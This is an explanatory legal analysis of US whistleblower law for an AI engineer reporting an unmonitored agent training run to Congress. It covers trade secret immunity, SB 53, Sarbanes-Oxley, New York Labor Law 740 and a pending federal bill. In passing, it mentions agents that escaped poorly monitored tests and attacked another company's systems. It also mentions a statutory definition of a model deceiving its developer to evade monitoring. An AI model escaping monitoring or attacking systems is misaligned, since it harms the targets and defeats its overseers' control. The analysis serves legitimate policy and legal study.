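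### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers more recipients. Under section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code, a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets these conditions:

- she makes it in confidence;
- she makes it to a federal, state or local government official, "directly or indirectly", or to a lawyer;
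- her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A senator or representative is a federal government official in the ordinary sense of the words. The Act does not define the term, and no appeals court appears to have settled whether the term includes legislators. A company could point out that other whistleblower laws name members of Congress, which suggests that Congress would have named them here if it had meant to include them. But the section uses the word "official", which is broader than "agency", and Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the provision, often received such reports. Most courts would probably count a legislator as a federal government official.

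An aide may not be an official, but the word "indirectly" probably covers someone who gives information to an aide for the member. The engineer should tell the aide at the start that the information is for the member, and ask the office to confirm in writing that it is receiving it in confidence. Testimony at a public hearing would not meet the first condition, even if the committee hid her face and name.

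#### Dangers that break no law

The third condition is the biggest obstacle for the engineer, because she knows of no violation. The section requires only a suspected violation, so she does not have to be right about the law, but a danger she believes to be lawful does not qualify. If she wants to persuade Congress to pass a new law, the company can also argue that she was not acting "solely" to report a violation of existing law.

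She might find a violation by comparing what happened with what the company has published. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks and how the company manages them, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a company that fails to meet these duties has broken California law. If the engineer's employer had promised in its framework to monitor agents during training, the gap she saw could be a violation. She should ask a lawyer before she speaks to Congress, because the immunity depends on what she suspected at the time.

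SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people with the relevant authority inside the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which may include the engineer. But it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the engineer may find it hard to connect one harmless run to harm on that scale.

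#### Trade secrets and other confidential facts

The fact that a monitor was off may not be a trade secret. A trade secret has to be valuable because competitors don't know it, and a rival would probably gain little from learning that another company neglected its monitoring. If it isn't one, the engineer might not need the federal immunity against a trade secret claim.

But her confidentiality agreement almost certainly covers more than trade secrets. The immunity expressly covers liability under "trade secret law" but not under contracts, so the company could sue her for breach of contract instead. Her lawyer could argue that an employer should not be able to avoid the immunity by relabelling its claim, but the Act's wording leaves room for dispute.

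### When courts refuse to enforce an agreement

Judges can refuse to enforce a contract if enforcing it would harm the public more than it would serve the parties. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a company had surveyed an oil well in Oklahoma and promised the well's owners to keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under neighbouring land, and the company told the neighbour. When the owners sued, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because it would have helped conceal a possible crime.

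The courts have mostly applied this principle to reports of illegal conduct, so the engineer would be asking a judge to extend it to conduct that is dangerous but legal. She could argue that Congress cannot regulate a risk it does not know about, and that a confidential conversation with an aide does much less damage to the company than a newspaper story would. The company could reply that a committee can subpoena the information if it needs it, and that no business could trust its staff if each employee decided when the public interest outweighed a contract. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

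California law may at least help an employee end a weak lawsuit early. She can ask a judge to strike out a claim based on statements made to a legislature, or about an issue a legislature is considering, and the company must then show that it has a good chance of winning. If the suit fails at this stage, the company normally pays her legal fees. But this procedure would not stop a sound claim for breach of contract, and it generally does not apply in private arbitration, which many employment contracts require.

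### Describing a practice and handing over files

The engineer's legal risk also depends on how much she gives to the legislator's office.

| What she gives | What her employer could claim | Whether staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the monitoring gap | Breach of confidentiality, and perhaps a weak trade secret claim | Yes |
| The settings file or alert log | The same, plus taking company property | It would help, but a committee can demand the company's own copy |
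| The code used for training | A strong trade secret claim | Very rarely |
| The model's weights | The strongest trade secret claim, and a serious security breach | No |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so they are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

OpenAI's 2026 policy allows employees to report concerns to Congress, but it lists taking documents outside the company's systems as theft, "unless protected by law". The 2024 policy expressly allowed staff to provide documents to agencies, but the 2026 section on external reports does not mention documents. The 2026 policy also lists using unauthorised communication channels as misconduct, which matters after the October 2026 dismissals over Signal. An employee could therefore break the policy by how they send a report, even if they follow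 the section on external reports.

Courts have ruled against whistleblowers who take too many documents. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied nearly eleven gigabytes of files, including many unrelated to her allegations. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court said that even if public policy protected some copying by whistleblowers, it would not excuse copying this indiscriminate.

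The trade secret immunity doesn't remove this risk either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee took documents from his office and gave them to his lawyer. A Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit at the start, because the employee had not yet shown that he took the documents only to report wrongdoing, and ordered him to hand them over. The immunity also doesn't excuse someone who breaks into files she has no permission to open.

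#### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. Google warns in its code of conduct that leaks can destroy its competitive advantage, and Meta warns in its own that they can reveal its product strategy. Meta treats even an accidental disclosure as a leak. Employees can seldom know which details would help a competitor. A company may also have spent years and billions of dollars on a method that an engineer could describe in a few paragraphs.

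Foreign governments also want this information. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI computing systems while working on ventures in China. Information may not be safe in Congress either. Hackers broke into the Congressional Budget Office in 2025, and an aide's email account is probably easier to attack than the systems where an AI developer stores its model weights. Google warns staff that giving technical data to a foreign national can count as an export, so an American employee who sent such data to a foreign parliament might break export-control law.

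These reasons justify keeping designs secret, but they apply much less to most safety reports. The engineer can say that an agent ran for 31 hours with its monitor off, and say who approved this and what the agent could reach, without explaining how the company built the model. Nothing in that account would help a foreign laboratory train a better model. If an aide asks about the architecture, the engineer can decline to answer and suggest that the committee ask the company.

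Sometimes the safety problem is harder to separate from the design. For example, an employee who wanted to warn Congress about the technique that The Information described in Astra would have to give some idea of what it did, but could describe its effect, such as how much of the model's reasoning had become unreadable to staff, and leave out the method. If an expert needs the method to judge the danger, the safest way to get it is for a committee that can store the answer securely to demand it from the company.

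### Testimony under subpoena

A valid subpoena from a congressional committee would require the engineer to testify, and she can face up to twelve months in prison for contempt if she ignores it. A private contract does not excuse her from answering, and many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. She would therefore have a much stronger defence against a claim that she broke the agreement than if she had testified voluntarily, even if the danger she described was lawful.

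Jeffrey Wigand's case shows that a company may sue anyway. Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, the tobacco company whose papers Merrell Williams copied, until it fired him in 1993. He signed a confidentiality agreement to receive his severance pay. The company later sued him for discussing those terms and suspended his benefits until he signed a stricter agreement.

In November 1995, lawyers suing the tobacco industry on behalf of the state of Mississippi subpoenaed Wigand for a deposition. Brown & Williamson obtained an order from a court in Kentucky, where he lived, forbidding him to reveal its secrets. A Mississippi judge allowed the deposition, but Wigand's lawyers warned him that he might go to jail when he returned home. He testified on 29 November that the company knew nicotine was addictive and that its lawyers had altered records of scientific discussions. The company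 denied his claims.

Brown & Williamson had also sued Wigand for breach of contract, theft and fraud, and its investigators compiled a 500-page file on his past. The Wall Street Journal examined the file and found little evidence for many of its most serious allegations. The deposition was supposed to be confidential, but the Journal published its contents in January 1996, less than two months after Wigand gave it. He never went to jail, and the company dropped its lawsuit in 1997 as part of a wider settlement between the tobacco industry and the states.

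The engineer would be in a stronger position than Wigand if the subpoena came from Congress, since a state court could not stop a committee from hearing her. But the subpoena would protect only her answers to the committee's questions, not what she had told staff earlier, and it would not let her copy new files from her employer's systems. In her first message, she could say only that she works for the company, knows something about its monitoring of training runs and would answer questions under subpoena. That reveals very little confidential information, though staff may want to know more before they ask the chair to issue a subpoena.

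The subpoena could also reveal that she is the source. Many confidentiality agreements require employees to tell the company about a legal demand before they answer it, so that its lawyers can object. If she were the only person to receive a subpoena, her employer would suspect that she had contacted Congress. Her lawyer could ask the committee to subpoena all twelve people who knew about the run, so that her subpoena would not identify her as the source.

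## Which US laws forbid retaliation for a report to a legislator

Even if the company cannot sue the engineer for talking to Congress, it may be able to dismiss her for it. No American law protects every private employee who tells a legislator about a danger at work. Congress and the states have protected particular groups of workers, often after a scandal in their industry. The bill that would protect AI employees was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

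In the meantime, the engineer needs an existing law that covers her as an employee, covers the subject of her report, and lists a legislator or an aide as someone she may tell. A law that fails any of these tests normally gives her no claim.

| Law | Employees covered | Subjects covered | Is a legislator a listed recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and their consolidated subsidiaries | Certain frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Yes, any member or committee of Congress |
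| Dodd-Frank Act | Staff of public or private companies who have reported to the SEC | Possible securities violations | Only if she has also reported to the SEC |
| Federal contractor laws | Staff of companies with federal contracts or grants | Misuse of contracts, and substantial and specific dangers | Yes, a member of Congress or a committee's representative |
| 5 U.S.C. 7211 | Federal employees | Any | Yes |
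| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Not by name, but a committee holding an inquiry probably counts |
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, violations of the state's frontier AI rules | Not by name, and "federal authority" may not include Congress |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Yes, including legislators' employees |
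| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | None | No |
| Illinois SB 315, section 20 (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, for Illinois's own AI rules | Not by name |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Not by name |

Section 7211 of title 5 protects the right to petition Congress and to give information on any subject to a member or committee, but only for people who work for the federal government.

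### Fraud at listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a listed company to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee for giving information about fraud to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". It also protects someone who causes information to be provided, so an employee who tells an aide in order to inform the member should qualify. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates complaints under the act, reproduces the text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

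Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed, and the Act extends to subsidiaries in a listed parent's consolidated accounts. It therefore covers Google DeepMind's staff in the United States, but probably not those in London, because American courts have generally refused to apply the Act to people who work abroad.

A bigger obstacle is that the employee must reasonably believe she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a violation of a federal law on fraud against shareholders. Training a model with its monitor off is none of these, although a company could commit fraud by telling investors that the monitor was on.

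The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows larger awards, but the Supreme Court narrowed its reach in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before contacting the SEC. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The ban therefore wouldn't protect an insider who had told only Congress.

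If an employee of a listed company writes to the SEC about suspected fraud before reporting it to Congress, Dodd-Frank can also cover the report to Congress. The Supreme Court explained that the protection applies even if the employer never learns of the SEC report and punishes the employee for the report to Congress.

### What a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to list their shares. A company comes under Sarbanes-Oxley when it registers its shares or has to start filing regular reports with the SEC, not when it hires banks or sends the SEC a confidential draft prospectus. In an ordinary public offering, coverage starts shortly before trading begins. In the months before that, an AI company has strong reasons to avoid bad news, and its employees do not yet have the Act's protection.

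Suppose the engineer's employer is publicly traded and states in its prospectus that it monitors every training run involving agents. She knows this is untrue. If she tells a member of Congress that the statement misleads investors, she has a good claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the law covers her, the subject of her report and the recipient. She has to prove only that she reasonably believed the company committed fraud, not that it did. The company would answer that no investor would care about one harmless unmonitored run, so her case would be stronger if the company often failed to monitor runs or had presented its monitoring as a reason to trust the company.

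If the company had warned in its prospectus that monitoring might sometimes fail, or had not mentioned monitoring there, the same report would probably be unprotected. A listing would therefore help her only if the company had said something misleading. Her report should also identify the misleading statement, because if she writes only that the run was dangerous, the company can later argue that she never reported fraud.

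An employee might report fraud before her company is listed and lose her job afterwards. The Act forbids a listed company to dismiss someone for reporting fraud, and its wording does not require the company to have been listed when she made the report. A court could reasonably protect her, but relying on this argument would be risky because her employer would certainly contest it.

Employees of a private company may sometimes have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley even if the company is not listed. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the law to employees of private contractors that worked for listed mutual funds. Many AI developers sell services to listed companies, but lower courts have usually limited the ruling to fraud connected with the listed company. Under that limit, an employee might be protected for reporting a false assurance about monitoring that helped a listed customer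 mislead its shareholders, but would not be protected for reporting a gap in training unrelated to the customer.

### Companies with federal contracts

A private AI company may already be subject to a federal law that protects reports to Congress, because the government buys its products. Congress has tied whistleblower protection to public money before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, the 2009 Recovery Act, an economic stimulus law, protected employees of private organisations that received its funds if they reported to a member of Congress or certain others.

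Two permanent laws now give similar protection to employees of federal contractors. Section 4712 of title 41 covers most civilian agencies' contractors, and section 4701 of title 10 covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect an employee who tells "a Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress" about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the engineer may well work for a contractor.

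These laws could give her a claim even though she knows of no violation, but it is unclear whether the danger she reports must relate to a federal contract. The laws expressly require that link for waste and legal violations, but not for dangers. Her employer could argue that Congress wrote them to protect public contracts, and that a training run for a commercial product has nothing to do with any contract. That argument would be weaker if the government were buying the model.

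Both laws mention committee representatives, but not the aides of an individual member. If an aide passes an employee's report to the member, a court might accept that as a report to the member, but reporting to committee staff is safer. Both laws also make exceptions for some intelligence work.

If one of these laws covers the engineer, she also has a good argument that clause 21, the House's ban on exposing whistleblowers, covers her.

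#### When a danger is substantial and specific

The best-known case on this standard concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, who lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and parkways less safe. The federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2011 a federal employment board ordered the government to reinstate her. Her case arose under the law for federal employees, but other courts could take the same approach to laws with the same wording.

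The engineer's case would be weak on likelihood and timing if she reported only a run that had ended without harm. It would be much stronger if she could say that the company still trains capable agents without monitoring, or plans to. Her report should therefore cover how often the monitor is off, what the agents can access and whether anything has changed since the run.

The Hugging Face breach would help an employee show that the harm is realistic, because agents attacked another company during tests that OpenAI was not properly monitoring. But the breach damaged computer systems, and a court would still want to know how a similar failure could endanger public health or safety. That would be much easier to show for an agent with access to hospital software than for one that could only waste computing time.

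### California

The example engineer lives in California, where two state laws might help her. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe the information they report reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The text published by FindLaw, a legal reference site, covers reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" and testimony or information given to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

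A congressional committee that has opened an inquiry into AI training would probably count as such a public body. A single member's office that has only received an email probably would not, and it is doubtful whether the office is a government agency. The engineer could improve her position by waiting until a committee asks her for information. The section also lets employers act against employees who reveal trade secrets, which is another reason for her to describe the gap without explaining how the model works.

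According to the text on FindLaw, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk. The rule covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate the matter. It does not mention legislators, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

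A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An engineer who maintained the monitoring system could reasonably argue that she was covered, but one who only scheduled the training runs would have a weaker argument. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law also excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

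On the current facts, the engineer would probably lose under both California laws. Section 1102.5 does not protect warnings about lawful conduct, and SB 53 protects them only if the danger meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. If her employer has a federal contract, the federal contractor laws are her best chance of a remedy.

She would be better protected if the gap broke a promise in the company's published safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding on large developers. Section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported it to a suitable recipient, though it would still be unclear whether a member's personal office qualifies. She could send the same report to the attorney general, whom SB 53 lists as a recipient, but if her employer discovered only the report to Congress, it could argue that it had dismissed her for that one. SB 53 also does not require the attorney general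 to keep her name secret.

#### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive that report.

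A warning sent through this channel could bypass the manager who approved the run and reach the board. That might have helped at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the alarm in July did not know what another team had seen in May. But the channel does not reach legislators, and the engineer would be anonymous among only twelve people. The Institute warns that companies can probably work out who made a report and that SB 53 does not expressly forbid them from trying.

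An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue for retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports sincerely on weak evidence and the company identifies her, she may have no claim.

### New York

New York's Labor Law 740 is the best state law for reports to legislators. Under the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, an employee may report to "the United States Congress, any state legislature, or any elected local governmental body", or to any member or employee of these. This includes a junior aide in a congressman's office and the staff of the New York City Council. The law covers former employees and individual contractors. It also protects someone who reasonably believes that a lawful practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

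Suppose the engineer works in the New York office instead of California. She and the aide are both covered, so her claim would depend mostly on whether the monitoring gap was dangerous enough. She would probably have a good case if the company still leaves capable agents unmonitored, but she would have a weak one if she knew only of a single run that ended without harm.

However, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before she goes to a public body. This protects companies from outside complaints about mistakes they would willingly correct, but it also means that an employer looking for the source of a report already has her name. In one of the earlier examples, an internal complaint raised the probability that the engineer was the source from 25 to 63 per cent.

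The law excuses her from giving notice in five situations. The most useful exception applies when she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it. The supervisor may be one of the twelve, or may have approved the run. She is also excused if she reasonably believes the company would destroy or conceal evidence, or if the danger is imminent and serious. She would be wise to write down her reasons at the time and give them to her lawyer.

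The notice rule also applies only to employees who volunteer a report. A separate paragraph, which does not require notice, protects someone who gives information to a public body already investigating the practice. If a committee has opened an inquiry into unmonitored training, the engineer could answer its questions without first complaining to her manager.

#### The RAISE Act

New York's law on frontier AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not directly protect whistleblowers. An early version of the bill would have protected employees, but the list of sections in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such protection. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) presents the removal as one of the changes in the final law, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes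 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it to an earlier amendment. The earlier text listed in Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* has no employee section either, which supports MultiState's account.

The omission matters less in New York than it might in another state, because Labor Law section 740 already protects AI workers. The RAISE Act may also strengthen their claims, because large developers will have to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*. From January, an engineer who saw her company break its framework could report a violation of law as well as a danger.

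Labor Law 740 may also be safer from federal interference. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that envisaged lawsuits against states over what it called "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A federal challenge could target the RAISE Act or SB 53, but Labor Law 740 would be much harder to describe as AI regulation because it also protects hospital nurses and factory workers.

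### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will introduce rules much like California's from 1 January 2027. Section 20 protects the same narrow group of staff and requires a similar anonymous internal channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of who can receive reports but does not mention legislators. The Act does not create a private right to sue over violations, so an employee would have to seek a remedy under another law.

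The Illinois Whistleblower Act is more useful because it already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to a government agency or to a public body conducting an investigation. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws outside New York protect only reports of legal violations. That may be true, but Illinois is another exception. It is harder to say whether a legislator's office counts as a government agency.

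SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that protects good-faith disclosure of "any violation of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act". Unlike the Whistleblower Act's general clauses on violations and dangers, this sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it protects a report to a legislator, and perhaps even one to a newspaper, although a court might be reluctant to go that far. It covers only violations, and the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act does not require developers to follow a safety framework until January 2028.

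The Act appears to cite the wrong section when it exempts employee reports from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but section 20 deals with employee reports, and section 30 deals with other legal duties. Illinois courts might correct this, and other exemptions could protect an employee's name. Until somebody fixes the wording, an employee should not assume that her report is exempt.

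### How an employee proves retaliation

Even if a law covers her, the engineer normally has to show that her employer knew or suspected she had made a protected report, that it acted against her, and that the report was at least part of the reason.

The laws differ on how large a part the report must have played in the employer's decision. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal contractor laws and both California laws, the employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway, which is much harder than giving a plausible reason for the dismissal.

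Suppose the company plans to cut ten jobs and a manager has ranked the engineer twelfth on the list of candidates for dismissal. After a member of Congress writes to the company about the unmonitored run, the manager moves her to ninth. If suspicion explains the change in her ranking, the report contributed to her dismissal, even though the job cuts are real and the company had considered her before it suspected anything. The company would struggle to prove that it would have dismissed her without the report.

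In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that an employee suing for retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not have to prove that the company meant to punish him. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, had complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. Murray won in the Supreme Court, but an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025 because the jury instructions were flawed.

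New York's law lets an employer defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, without the clear and convincing evidence that California requires. The engineer could therefore find causation harder to prove in New York than in California, even if the report and its recipient both qualify under New York's law.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows why causation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about her objections, since she had raised them internally. The dispute is about why it dismissed her, and most of the evidence that would settle it is inside the company.

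#### Secrecy and the employer's knowledge

If the member's letter doesn't name the engineer, the company can dismiss her in a reorganisation, and her manager can testify that he didn't know who had talked to Congress. Even if he is lying, her claim fails unless she can show that he knew.

The company's search for the source is often the best evidence against the company. If security staff listed everyone who had opened the settings file, asked the engineer to unlock her phone or questioned her about contact with Washington, she can use this to show that the company suspected her. A court can also make the company hand over relevant internal messages. A dismissal a week after the letter is stronger evidence of retaliation than one a year later. But the twelve people are all obvious suspects, so she would want evidence that the company suspected her more than the others.

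The congressional office could help the employee by confirming when she made the report, but it might decline, since legislative privilege lets members resist demands for evidence about their work. She should therefore keep her own dated record of the report, preferably with her lawyer. That record would prove that she made the report, but not that her employer knew about it.

If the company is close to identifying an employee who reported confidentially, she could choose to reveal herself by having her lawyer write that she made a protected report and that the company must not retaliate. If the company then dismissed her, it could no longer claim that it didn't know about the report. This makes sense in New York, or at a listed company if she reported fraud. In California, if no law covers her report, the letter would give the company her name and do very little to protect her.

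#### An innocent colleague

Section 1102.5 in California protects employees if their employer believes they have disclosed information to a government agency or may do so. A colleague who had never contacted Congress could therefore sue if the company dismissed him on suspicion, although he would face the same limits on subjects and recipients as the engineer. The section also protects an employee whose relative is a whistleblower, which matters in a region where couples often work for the same AI company.

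New York's law protects an employee who has reported, objected or taken part in an inquiry. A colleague who was suspected of reporting but had done none of these would have difficulty claiming its protection. But a colleague who was suspected because he had complained to his supervisor could rely on that complaint, which the law also protects.

### Deadlines, arbitration and remedies

Many technology companies require employees to bring disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury and the outcome may stay confidential. Whether the engineer can avoid arbitration depends on which law she brings her claim under.

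| Law | Usual deadline | Where the claim starts | Can her contract require arbitration? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days | OSHA | No | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees |
| Federal contractor laws | 3 years | The agency's inspector general | Possibly | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses and legal fees |
| California 1102.5 | 3 years in court | State court or the Labor Commissioner | Usually | Lost pay and other damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
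| New York 740 | 2 years | Court | Usually | Reinstatement or future pay, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages for wilful violations |

Sarbanes-Oxley gives an employee 180 days to file a complaint with OSHA, normally counted from the day she learns of her dismissal. Someone who kept her report secret can easily miss that deadline. The engineer might accept the story about a reorganisation and discover nine months later that security staff had named her as a suspect. By then she would need an exception to the deadline. Filing would end any remaining secrecy, because OSHA has to notify the employer. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury.

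The Institute for Law & AI observes that a $10,000 penalty is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions. Lost earnings matter more, especially if the employee can recover shares she would have received had she stayed. Shares in a private company can be hard to value, and she would have to pay lawyers in the meantime. She also faces a small risk in New York, where a court may order an employee to pay the company's legal costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

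Most of these remedies come too late for an employee on a work visa. Someone with an H-1B visa, which is common at American technology companies, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Those 60 days could end long before OSHA reaches a decision. New York's law treats threats to contact the immigration authorities as retaliation, but it cannot extend an employee's visa.

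SB 53 offers covered employees a faster remedy. A court can order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. The order can keep an employee in her job while the case continues, and an appeal alone does not suspend it. This could help her more than a large award several years later. Tech Policy Press still criticises SB 53 for lacking a proper set of remedies and a time limit for claims.

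### How often employees win

Few federal complaints end in a formal finding for the employee. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in the first three years of decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to the Labor Department's administrative judges. Many lost on legal grounds, such as missing the deadline or working for a company the Act did not cover, before anyone decided whether the employer had retaliated.

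The pattern has not changed much since. In the years around 2020, OSHA found for employees in about 2 per cent of the cases it closed under all the whistleblower laws it enforces. Roughly a fifth to a quarter were settled, and most of the rest were dismissed or withdrawn. The cases came from many kinds of workers, including truck drivers, railway workers and bank staff, and few, if any, involved frontier AI companies.

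The low rate of formal wins makes the process look worse than it is, because employers have a reason to settle strong cases before OSHA rules on them, and some complaints are weak. But a settlement may not give the employee her job back, and the public may still not learn about the danger she reported. Moberly's results suggest that the engineer should find out whether a law covers her before she contacts a legislator, while she can still change the recipient or wording of her report.

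## Bills that would protect AI employees who report dangers

Congress is considering one bill written specifically to protect AI employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. According to LawAI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that existing law had gaps. Whistleblower Network News reported that Grassley also said AI whistleblowers had come to him to say "that things aren't right".

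### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in business who pays such a person for work. The company does not have to be listed on a stock exchange or develop AI, so a bank employee who reported an illegal use of AI in lending would have the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI.

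An employee could report an "AI security vulnerability", which means a security lapse that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". Poorly guarded model weights are one example. The employee would not have to show that the lapse endangered anyone or that the company had handled it badly. The definition fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because the agents in that case escaped rather than being stolen.

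An employee could also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second meaning matters most to the engineer because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. Courts would probably judge the danger by the standard they used in the Park Police case, which is a much lower bar than the catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

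The words about the company's response have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete them. They argue that no comparable federal law has such a condition, that an employee would have to show both a danger and a poor response to it, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

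They probably overstate the burden. The bill protects a report about anything the employee "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, so she would need good reason, but not proof, to think the company's response was inadequate. But an engineer often can't see how her company responded. If managers discussed the monitoring gap at a meeting she did not attend, she may have little basis for judging the response either way.

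One argument for keeping the words is that developers test models to find dangers, and a company that finds and contains one has done what the public would want. But Congress may need to hear about contained dangers too, especially if the containment depends on one company's care. Deleting the words would also spare employees from guessing whether a court would find the company's response good enough.

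### Members of Congress and their staff

The bill protects reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", the attorney general, regulators and law enforcement agencies. It also protects reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The engineer could go to Congress without telling her manager first, which New York's Labor Law 740 normally does not allow.

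S. 1792 does not mention legislative staff. Committees do most of their work through staff, so a report to a committee lawyer would almost certainly be protected. A report to an aide in a member's personal office is less certain to be. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects someone who causes information to be provided to a member, but S. 1792 has no such wording. The engineer could reduce the risk by addressing her message to the member by name. Congress could remove the risk by adding "or employee", as New York did.

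State legislators, city councils, journalists and outside safety researchers are not on the list either, so the bill would not have protected OpenAI's employees for talking to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the contact at issue in the October 2026 dismissals. It could have protected the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, if they reasonably believed that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

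### Complaints, deadlines and compensation

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The burden of proof would be the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, as would her right to go to federal court if the department took too long.

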